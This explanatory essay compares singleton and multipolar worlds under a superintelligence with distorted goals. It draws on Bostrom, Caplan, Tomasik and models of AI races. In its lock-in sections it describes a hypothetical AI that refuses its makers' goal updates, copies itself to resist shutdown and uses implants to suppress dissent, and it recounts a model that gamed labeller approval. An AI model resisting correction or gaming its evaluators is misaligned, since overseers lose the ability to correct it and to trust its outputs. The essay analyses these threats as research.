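# One superintelligence or several: the chance of stopping or escaping an AI with distorted goals

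## What are a singleton, a multipolar world and a distorted-goal superintelligence?

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A multipolar world has several powers (AIs, states or alliances), none of which can overrule all the others. Both terms are common in writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, because such an AI might come to rule alone or have to share the world with rivals.

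Much of that writing is about whether humans would survive. A less familiar worry is that a superintelligence might keep people alive because its goal involves them, but get something important about their welfare wrong, so that they live in conditions they would never choose. Whether those people would be better off with one power in the world or several depends on what the other powers would do. They might stop the AI or take in people who flee from it, but they might also make things worse by fighting it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence is mostly argument and simple models, plus some experiments on current AI systems.

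### One power or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. In his definition, the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could challenge it, but many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

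Under this definition, the agency can take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. A singleton does not need a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, Bostrom would count the values, together with everyone who holds them, as one agency. A moral code could also be a singleton. He imagines a code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people keep it, and can spot and punish those who do not, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is prescriptive enough, the whole world then acts in a coordinated way.

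Bostrom points out that a singleton might also contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and that a machine at the top might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. He argues that all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which is his main reason for thinking a good one might be worth having. But a bad one could ruin the whole civilisation, perhaps for ever. When a single state goes bad, by contrast, other states may intervene and some of its people may emigrate.

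The word "multipolar" comes from international relations. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has an entry on polarity (2021) that gives a strict sense, more than two centres of power, and a looser one, more than one. Writers on AI tend to use the looser sense, but they differ on what counts as a centre of power. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* covers any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count only superintelligences, and ask whether one or several of them will shape the future. A world with one superintelligence and a few nuclear-armed states that it cannot yet overrule is multipolar by LessWrong's definition, but probably not by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's. LessWrong's definition is more useful for people in danger, because a human state might also be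 able to stop an AI or shelter refugees.

Counting AIs can mislead in other ways. Ten AIs that agree on a common policy and enforce it together would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. A planet split into sealed territories, each with its own AI, would technically be multipolar, but the people in each territory would be in about the same position as under a singleton. The prospects of people in a bad territory depend mainly on whether an outside power can intervene.

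### Goals that are nearly right

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing a world under one AI with a world of many, gives a range of outcomes for a singleton whose goals do not match human ones. At best "we will get paperclipped", and at worst there is suffering on a vast scale. "Paperclipped" refers to a stock example of an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips and kills people because it has other uses for the matter they are made of. A distorted-goal superintelligence has a goal that, unlike the paperclip AI's, involves people or their welfare but gets something important about them wrong.

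How could that come about? *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the risks of advanced AI, observes that alignment (the fit between an AI's goals and those of the people it is supposed to serve) plausibly comes in degrees. It would be natural to assume that outcomes improve steadily as the fit gets closer. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his site Reducing Suffering, argues that they may not. Somewhere between an AI that ignores people and one that cares for them properly lie what he calls near misses, attempts to give an AI human values that almost succeed and so produce a disaster that a complete failure would not. (In ordinary safety work a near miss is an accident in which nobody got hurt. Here it is close to the opposite.)

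Tomasik's starkest example is SignFlip. An AI contains a function V that scores every possible future and perfectly represents what humanity values, and its makers tell it to maximise V. Then an error, such as a cosmic ray striking the memory or a programmer omitting a minus sign, makes the AI maximise −V instead, so it seeks the future that humans would rate worst. A more accurate V makes the result worse, because it lets the AI find the true minimum more precisely. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would protect against the cosmic ray, and independent teams could check the sign.

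Something like SignFlip did happen in 2019, on a very small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* describes an experiment in which human labellers chose the best of four continuations of a text, and researchers trained a language model to write what the labellers preferred. A second term in the training signal, the KL penalty, kept the model's output close to natural language. During a rewrite of the code, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluently while being trained to get the lowest possible ratings. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

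This is a real case of an AI maximising what people rated worst, and it shows that sign errors do get into training code. We can't infer much from it about how likely a disaster is, because the output stayed coherent only because one bug flipped two signs at once, and the model had no power over anyone. Its makers could discard it, and they suggested a version of the cord in Toyota's factories that would let any labeller halt a training run that was going wrong.

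Checking the signs would not catch every error of this kind. One example, from Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2026 interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, is a model trained on harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite soup or composer. The model inferred that the tastes were Hitler's and began to identify as him. The training data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

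In *Hyperexistential separation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, argues from the sign-flip problem that the first powerful AI systems should not contain a full description of human values. Most simple goals would only kill us, he says. To aim for something worse than death, an AI must be able to identify what people would find worse than death, and a full description of human values would let it do so. Designers might, for example, have human labellers give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". If the sign then flipped, the AI would have no information to identify a fate worse than extinction.

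That rule helps less with Tomasik's other example, MisconfiguredMinds, in which humans ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI tries to do this, and its goal isn't reversed, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It builds astronomical numbers of abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik thinks the suffering would be far less dense than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't optimising for it, and he considers the scenario only slightly more realistic.

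### The contentment maximiser

Both of those examples are mostly about minds that the AI creates. An invented case is more useful for considering people who are already alive when it takes power. Suppose everyone wears a sensor that gives a contentment reading $c$ from 0 to 100, and the AI maximises the number of living people with $c \geq 80$.

Such an AI has a strong reason to keep people alive and to make more of them, but no reason to care how it raises their readings. Drugs or an implant may do this more easily than friendship, work or freedom, and the AI can treat a person's objection as one more thing that lowers the reading. If the sensor is accurate, the victims do feel content, and the harm is that they have lost nearly everything else they wanted from life. If the sensor tracks some outward or chemical sign that the AI can hold steady while the person feels something else, they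 may be in agony with a reading of 95. The pass mark causes further harm because a person stuck at 10 and a person stuck at 79 both add nothing to the score. Once the AI has given up on getting someone over the mark, it loses nothing by letting them get worse.

The 2019 experiment also contains a mild example of an old problem, the gap between a measure and what people wanted to measure. OpenAI also trained the model to summarise news articles, using 60,000 comparisons by labellers. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new. The labellers preferred these summaries to ones that humans had written, though the researchers themselves thought the human ones were better. The researchers attribute this to the labellers wanting to work fast, since copied text is quick to approve. The code worked correctly, but the model had learned to satisfy the labellers,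 which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

An AI could also acquire a distorted goal by faithfully copying its makers' values. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) treat uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values as a separate danger from misaligned AI. One form they list is an AI that optimises measures that leave out suffering. Their argument is about values and has no experiment behind it, but the contentment maximiser fits the description well. A government that already judged its policies by a wellbeing index might build such a maximiser with good intentions and no technical fault.

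### Does alignment work raise the risk before it lowers it?

If near misses are possible, some alignment work might make them more likely. Tomasik compares the risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere in between. With no alignment research, he supposes, humanity gets something like the paperclip maximiser, and the risk of a near miss is close to zero because nobody tried to give the AI human values. With perfect research the risk is zero, and between these extremes it rises and then falls.

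The chance of a near miss rises and then falls as alignment research improves because it is the product of two chances. The first is that the AI's goal is about people at all, and the second is that such a goal is wrong in a disastrous way. Better research raises the first and lowers the second. As a toy example, suppose research quality $a$ runs from 0 to 1 and the two chances are $a$ and $1 - a$. Their product $a(1 - a)$ is zero at both ends and peaks at one quarter when $a$ is one half. Nobody knows the real curves, or which side of the peak the world is on now, so the argument doesn't show whether another year of alignment research would make near misses more or less likely.

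Even a very small chance of SignFlip could matter a great deal. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain, and that with SignFlip it would contain all the suffering it could. By this simple calculation, if the chance of SignFlip is above one in a million, building concern for suffering into an AI does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik does not endorse this conclusion and says he has no settled view on it.

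He also doubts, for good reasons, that near misses are worse overall than other failures. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate tortured minds if doing so helped its planning. Many near-miss AIs might misunderstand what sentience is and create less of it, and so perhaps less suffering, than an AI that served human wishes exactly. But the few cases close to SignFlip might be so terrible that they outweigh the rest even at low odds. Anthony DiGiovanni is similarly cautious in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*. He counts near misses among several reasons why more alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing the risk of extreme suffering, but he also lists benefits, such as avoiding an uncontrolled AI that runs suffering minds for its own purposes.

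### Suffering risks, and why escape matters

Such dangers are called suffering risks, or s-risks. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as the risk of an outcome that brings intense suffering in amounts far greater than all that has occurred on Earth so far. Factory farming does not meet this threshold, according to *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018). The contentment maximiser might not meet it either with only today's population, but an AI that scores itself by headcount would create more people.

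Baumann sorts s-risks into three classes. Incidental s-risks are side effects of an agent pursuing some other goal without caring enough about the suffering to avoid it. In agential s-risks, an agent means to cause harm, for example out of sadism or revenge, or to carry out a threat. Natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals across many planets, need no powerful agent, and Baumann finds them the least worrying. SignFlip is clearly agential. MisconfiguredMinds is harder to place because Tomasik calls its suffering incidental, while DiGiovanni discusses an AI with a flawed conception of happiness under the agential heading, since the AI deliberately produces the mental states that turn out to be miserable.

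In all of these cases the victims are alive, so other powers could still help them. A rival that arrives ten years after an AI kills everyone is too late to help, but if the AI has instead kept ten billion people in misery, the rival can still end their suffering. If $N$ people suffer at a steady rate $s$ until a rescue at time $T$, the total suffering is $N \times s \times T$, so halving the wait halves the total. Getting some of the people out also lowers the total by reducing $N$, even if nobody can stop the AI itself.

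Sotala and Gloor's example of a personal fate worse than death is prolonged torture "with no chance of rescue", followed by death. For whole populations, they distinguish between miserable lives outnumbering happy ones at some point in time and doing so across everyone who will ever live. A catastrophe of the first kind can become one of the second kind if nobody ends it, which is why lock-in is so frightening. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "lock-in" for events after which some distribution of power, values or institutions is effectively permanent.

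Rescue would not undo all the harm. People could not get back the years they had lost, and a contentment maximiser might have altered their brains so much that they no longer wanted to leave or could not live without the implant. It would also have a reason to keep them, because its score would fall with each contented person it could no longer count. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, could let a shipload of refugees go with little effect on its goal, provided they posed no threat and took nothing it needed.

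## Why would a distorted singleton be so hard to undo?

Only a power outside the AI's control could rescue the people under a contentment maximiser, and a singleton by definition leaves no such power within reach. Bostrom lists five processes that limit the damage when one state among many goes bad. Competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign science and technology may spread to it, and better societies may inspire reform or revolution. He argues that none of these would work in a bad singleton. He based the list on human states, so some of these processes might not work well on an AI even if it had rivals.

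### Five processes that need an outside world

Competition hurts a bad regime only if a rival grows faster and can use its lead to put pressure on the regime. Bostrom's example is a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. A singleton has no rivals, so it can be wasteful without falling behind. But competition punishes inefficiency, not cruelty. A contentment maximiser that ran its factories well and kept its people in sealed rooms might grow as fast as a decent rival, or faster, since it would spend nothing on what people want beyond a high contentment reading. Unless the distortion slowed the AI's growth, competition alone would do little for the victims even in a multipolar world.

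Intervention needs an outside power that is strong enough to win and has a reason to try. No such power exists under a singleton. In a multipolar world, intervention may be the most important of the five, because force can work even on an AI that no argument would persuade.

People harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* puts it, because they would have nowhere else to go. The same would be true under a singleton, since moving between its regions would leave them under the same ruler.

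Foreign technology helps only if someone does research that the ruler doesn't control and the results can get in. Fax machines and photocopiers got through the Iron Curtain and helped people learn about the outside world and organise resistance. For the victims of a contentment maximiser, the most useful import might be a safe way to remove the implant. Under a singleton, everyone who could invent such a method lives in the AI's domain, and the AI can decide what they work on.

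A better society can serve as an example only if someone can see it and act on what they see, and under a singleton there is no independent society to see. Even if the AI had rivals, the example of a better society probably wouldn't persuade it. It could study a free country in detail and see only that many people had readings below 80. The AI's subjects might be inspired, but they would still need a way to overthrow it.

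Intervention, emigration and smuggled technology could still threaten a distorted AI that had rivals, but competition from those rivals and the example they set would threaten it much less. A multipolar world would therefore help the AI's victims less than the history of human dictatorships suggests.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was inherent or a lucky accident. He has few cases to go on. For example, he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as a single data point because it was so interconnected.

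Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and Caplan sees every reason to think Hitler would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors softened the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union fell apart.

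Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects the explanation that these systems changed because they didn't work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

He argues that the leaders changed their minds mostly because other countries existed. People in the non-totalitarian world were visibly richer and happier, and high officials were especially likely to see this for themselves. A regime could shield its future leaders from the outside world by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then learn nothing from abroad and fall behind, perhaps so far that its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

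A totalitarian world state would not face this choice. Its elites would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply correctly than "avoid the changes that threaten the regime".

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years, and then lasts for at least a thousand, at 5%. If the number of independent countries does not fall, his figure is 0.1%, and if it falls to one, 25%. He admits that these are guesses. Still, the 250-fold gap between the last two shows how much protection he thinks an outside world provides. (A thousand years is also a long way short of for ever.)

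When Caplan summarised his chapter in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), a reader named Herb Kahler objected that a world government would have no external enemy, so a would-be despot would lose the usual excuse for taking extraordinary powers. Orwell made a related point in *1984*, where three totalitarian states keep each other in power by staying at war. The lack of an enemy may weaken a human world dictatorship, but an AI that can run its domain without human supporters doesn't need an enemy to justify its powers or stir up fervour.

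Caplan thinks that Orwell's three-state world would be more stable than the twentieth century, because every country would be about equally miserable and none would make the others look bad. Likewise, if all the powers in a multipolar world had distorted goals, their subjects would have nowhere better to flee to and no decent society to learn from. His argument therefore supports a multipolar world only if at least one power treats people well.

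### How an AI could make its rule permanent

Totalitarian states have typically fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession plans, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum. A singleton has no outside enemy to lose a war to, and an AI at the top might also be able to deal with resistance and succession.

A distorted singleton would start by protecting its goals. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists self-preservation and the preservation of final goals among the proposed examples. DiGiovanni explains that an AI would want to preserve its goals because it judges every plan, including any plan to change those goals, by the goals it has now.

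Suppose the contentment maximiser expects to keep ten billion people at a reading of 80 or more. Its makers offer an update that would make it respect people's choices, and it predicts that only six billion people would then reach 80. Its present goal is to maximise the number of people who reach 80, so it refuses an update that would lower that number by four billion. It might understand that the update describes what its makers wanted all along, but it would still refuse, because doing what they wanted was never part of its goal.

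The AI would then copy itself to many places, so that no single fire, fault or act of sabotage could destroy it. The copies could also do the work that a human dictator has to leave to soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might turn against him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that human regimes would find it much easier to secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters than of human ones.

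Copies can also correct each other's errors. Suppose that each copy's record of the goal has a probability $p$ of becoming corrupted in a given year, independently of the others, and that once a year the copies compare records and all adopt the majority version. In the worst case, where the corrupted records all agree, three copies settle on the wrong goal with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. With eleven copies it is less than one in a quadrillion, and the chance of any failure in a billion years is below one in a million.

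This calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. Voting can't correct a design flaw or a virus that affects every copy at once. It also preserves whatever goal the copies began with, however bad. After a SignFlip, for instance, error-correcting memory would protect the reversed goal from a second cosmic ray that would otherwise have restored the original.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI with general human-level abilities would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that competently pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends their work as the best extended discussion of lock-in. The argument is about what technology would allow, and nobody has tested it on anything close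 to that timescale.

The AI would also have to guard against challengers. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Caplan is less impressed by surveillance alone, because the twentieth-century regimes were already good at crushing open dissent. They could not find the hidden sceptics rising through the party, but he suggests that brain scans might one day do so. He also considers drugs or genetic engineering that would make people want to do what the government asked, leaving it little need for violence. The contentment maximiser might get this protection as a by-product, because an implant that raises people's readings could also remove the discontent that would lead them to rebel.

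Succession is the easiest of these problems for an AI to solve. Caplan says it is reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if life-extension technology had kept them in peak condition. Software does not age, and if one machine fails, a copy with the same goal can take over. The AI therefore never has to hand power to a successor who might change its policies, as Khrushchev changed Stalin's.

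*What is lock-in?*, a post that collects definitions of the term, gives one by Riedel in which an AI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that began on Earth. This definition requires both that the AI has no strong rivals and that its goals stay stable. In DiGiovanni's version, the first AI able both to outcompete other AIs and to lock in its goals could bring about a state of the world that lasts for a very long time.

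### The case for stability

The same methods would protect a good singleton, and there are strong reasons to want one. Bostrom points out that arms races are expensive even when they don't end in war, and could lead to enormous destruction or extinction if they do. He also cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, competing colonists would burn up the resources of space in their rush to claim them. Bostrom worries too that evolution among many independent agents could favor those whose lives aren't worth living, and a singleton could change which traits succeed. He adds that a singleton created before a breakthrough might share its benefits more fairly than a state or person that made it first and used the lead against everyone else.

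LessWrong's *Singleton* mentions that a friendly AI at the top could prevent any unfriendly AI from arising later, which may be the biggest attraction of a singleton for people worried about near misses. In a multipolar world, each new superintelligence is another chance to get human values slightly wrong. As a toy example, if a hundred independent projects each have a 1% chance of producing a distorted AI, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If the first project produced a good singleton, it could stop the rest. But in a multipolar world, other powers might be able to contain a distorted AI, so the 63% is the chance that a dangerous AI arises and is little guide to how much harm it would do.

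*The Time of Perils* (2025), an article on long-term extinction risk, argues that a world system of governance would reduce that risk significantly. This is a good reason to want stability, but stability doesn't rule out s-risks, because a world safe from extinction can still be full of suffering. A distorted singleton that needs living people might protect them very carefully from extinction.

Permanence multiplies whatever the singleton is doing. Suppose it is good with probability $p$ and then adds $g$ units of value a year, and is otherwise bad and does $h$ units of harm a year. If it lasts $T$ years, the expected result is

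$$T\,[\,pg - (1-p)h\,].$$

The gamble is worth taking only if $p$ is greater than $h/(g+h)$, so a longer $T$ raises the stakes but doesn't change whether to take it. Someone who thinks a bad singleton would do ten times as much harm each year as a good one would do good would need to be about 91% confident of getting a good one. Nobody knows the real values, and people who give special weight to extreme suffering would require much more than 91%.

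In correspondence that Caplan reports, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system of states does. Caplan replied that a democratic world government would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, and that there would then be no free world outside to act as a safety valve. Stable goals would partly answer Caplan's worry, since an AI that began with good goals and protected them would be less likely to decay than a parliament. But the danger would then lie mainly in the choice of those goals, which its makers would have to get right before seeing the results.

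*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the same difficulty in discussing how the United States could assure other countries that its AI systems would not help violate their sovereignty. A method that locked in respect for sovereignty could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. It would probably also have to suppress people's ability to modify an AI's goals, and many researchers consider that ability a basic protection against accidents.

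### Could a permanent singleton still fail?

The AI's goals might drift. *Demonstrating Restraint* observes that AI systems already help to build their successors, so a guarantee about one system is worth little unless it carries over to the next. One solution is for each system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the guarantee. Developers already struggle to steer AI behaviour reliably, and doing so across many generations would presumably be harder. If each generation had a 99.9% chance of passing on its goals intact, the goals would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand generations.

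A superintelligence might be much better than its makers at preserving goals through upgrades, but a singleton can also simply stop upgrading. An AI with powerful rivals has to keep improving itself or fall behind, and every redesign risks changing its goals. A singleton can settle for a version that is good enough and keep it for a million years, much like Caplan's world state that stagnates in safety. Rivals might therefore make a distorted AI's goals less permanent, even if they never attack it. But the change might not help its victims. A contentment maximiser whose goal drifted might come to care about people properly, or it might stop caring about them at all and kill them for the space they take up.

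A more basic objection is that a powerful AI may not have one fixed goal to protect. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes that an intelligent agent is a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines everything else it wants. In living things, many mechanisms throughout the body serve as proxies for evolutionary fitness, and no separate module holds the organism's values. The values of a large language model come mostly from the many people who wrote its training texts. On this view, having many values keeps intelligence adaptive in an unpredictable world, and a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them.

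That description fits current language models better than the contentment maximiser does, and it makes the lock-in of one simple goal look less likely. But it gives less reason to think that a bad singleton would correct its values. An AI can preserve a mixture of values as easily as a single one, and the mixture could still be wrong about what makes a human life go well. A singleton would also face a more predictable world than its predecessors did, because it would control most of it.

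Copies of the AI might also turn against each other. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, a discussion of the forbidden book inside *1984*, Caplan says Orwell badly underrated conflict between factions of the ruling party, which Caplan would expect to destabilise most totalitarian regimes. Copies of an AI have little to fight about if they all want as many contented people as possible, wherever those people are. But if each copy wants its own sensors to register as many contented people as possible, the copies have different aims even though they run the same code, and they might compete for people to count.

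Distance would make such splits harder to repair. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so sending a question from one side to the other and getting an answer would take about 200,000 years. DiGiovanni warns that distances like these could severely weaken coordination between settled civilisations. Scattered copies with the same values would still form a singleton, but if their values diverged it would break up, most likely at its far edges first. People on Earth might have to wait a very long time for help from those edges.

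They might have to wait even longer for aliens. Under Bostrom's definition, an AI with an alien civilisation within reach was never a singleton. Nobody knows whether such a civilisation exists, could defeat the AI, or would care about humans. A rescue a million years from now would also come too late for anyone alive when the AI took over, unless the AI had found a way to keep them alive and counted. A singleton that lasted eighty years would be about as bad for them as a permanent one.

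The remaining possibility is to build some protection into the singleton itself. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies. If one region adopted a disastrous way of life, its people could move to another, learn from it or copy its inventions. This would restore several of the five protective processes and partly answer the objection that a singleton makes a whole civilisation depend on a single system.

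Internal diversity protects against mistakes made in the regions, but a distorted goal is a mistake at the top. LessWrong's description of a singleton allows for diverse forms of organisation within strict limits that the singleton guarantees. The contentment maximiser might allow a thousand different religions and styles of architecture if none of them affected the readings. It might even encourage variety, since Bostrom notes that a superintelligent singleton could increase internal diversity where this served its goals. But it would have no reason to allow a region where people took out their implants. Diversity would protect people from a distorted goal only if they had the power to change that goal. A democratic singleton could give them that power, but its makers would have to build it in before the AI had a distorted goal to defend.

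## Does dividing power lower the expected suffering by itself?

A multipolar world gives a distorted AI's victims some hope of outside help, but it also contains more AIs that could go wrong. We can separate these effects by starting with a world in which the powers ignore each other completely.

### One large gamble or five small ones

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each superintelligence has a 20% chance of a distorted goal, independently of the others. In one world, a single AI rules everyone. In another, five AIs each rule a fifth of the population.

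| Share of people under distorted rule | Chance with one AI | Chance with five AIs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 32.8% |
| One fifth | 0% | 41.0% |
| Two fifths | 0% | 20.5% |
| Three fifths | 0% | 5.1% |
| Four fifths | 0% | 0.6% |
| Everyone | 20% | 0.032% |
| **Expected share** | **20%** | **20%** |

Each of the five AIs has a 20% chance of ruining a fifth of the world, which adds 4 percentage points to the expected share, for a total of 20%. The total would be the same if the AIs held unequal shares or their chances of going wrong weren't independent. If all five shared a flaw and always went wrong together, the last column would match the one beside it, but the expected share would still be 20%.

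Dividing power changes the spread of outcomes. The chance that everyone lives under distorted rule falls from 20% to about 0.03%, while the chance that at least some people do rises from 20% to about 67%. If suffering is proportional to the number of people under distorted rule, the expected suffering stays the same. That assumption roughly holds for the contentment maximiser, which could support about a fifth as many people with a fifth of the world's resources.

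### What could change the average

Any difference in expected suffering has to come from what the powers do to each other, or from a change in the chance that an AI has a distorted goal. For a singleton, the expected suffering is

$$p_1 D,$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that the singleton has a distorted goal and $D$ is the suffering in a world wholly under distorted rule. For several powers it is

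$$p_n D(1-c)(1-e) + K.$$

Here $p_n$ is the chance that any given AI has a distorted goal. Other powers prevent a share $c$ of the suffering by checking such an AI, people avoid a share $e$ of the rest by leaving, and conflict and threats between the powers add suffering $K$. A singleton has no outside powers to check it or for people to escape to, so its formula has no $c$ or $e$.

Suppose $D$ is 100, $p_1$ is 0.2, $p_n$ is 0.25, $c$ is 0.3 and $e$ is 0.1. The singleton's expected suffering is 20. With several powers, it starts at 25. Checking lowers it to 17.5, exit lowers it to 15.75, and $K$ is then added. Several powers are better only if $K$ is below 4.25.

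These numbers are also invented, but they show how small the margin can be. Without checking or exit, several powers would be worse by 5 units even with no conflict. If $K$ were zero, checking and exit would still have to remove more than a fifth of the suffering to make up for the rise from 0.2 to 0.25. $K$ is an expected value, so a 1% chance of a conflict that caused 500 units of suffering would add 5 units and use up the whole margin.

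### Racing and the chance of distortion

The usual reason given for why $p_n$ might be larger than $p_1$ is that rivals hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment work, draw resources away from safety research and make it harder for the racers to cooperate on that research. Companies already face a mild form of this pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

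Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea into a simple model. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1-m$ and a disaster at 0, where $m$ measures the enmity between the teams.

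Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $sm$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{sm}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{mn},$$

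up to a maximum of 1. With $\mu$ and $m$ both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity cuts these figures to zero and 60%.

Extra teams also raise the danger if everyone knows everyone's capability, but they can lower it if each team knows only its own. In that case, weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. For example, with $m$ at 0.5 and $\mu$ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. A large $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

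In most later models, more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

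*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race with illustrative numbers. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these percentages are little evidence of the real risk. The more useful result is that the same three labs have only a 6% chance of catastrophe if a common rule sets the pace of research for all of them. In this model, at least, several developers can be fairly safe if they don't race.

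A bigger problem with using these models to compare a singleton with several powers is that the five teams may well be competing to create a singleton, since Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the first AI will be very powerful. If one team succeeds, racing has raised $p_1$. Racing makes $p_n$ larger than $p_1$ only if the singleton would come from a less hurried project, or if several powers would keep racing after the first superintelligence arrived.

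Developers may even race because they hope to rule alone. When Gan makes the prize depend half as much on arrival dates, the chance of catastrophe with three labs falls from 75% to 49%. Developers who expected latecomers to keep a secure share of the world might therefore have less reason to cut corners, and $p_n$ could be lower than $p_1$.

Fear of disaster might also slow them down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which the leader pauses. The leader is willing to pause because its rival will also have reason to do so once it catches up.

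But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous disaster need not deter a race to be first. Each competitor would suffer the disaster whoever caused it, so the harm counts equally against moving now and against waiting. Restraint seems to depend on whether rivals can see and respond to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pausing harder to sustain. In the 2013 model, knowing more about rivals makes the outcome worse, but there each team picks its level of safety once and can't reward another team's caution.

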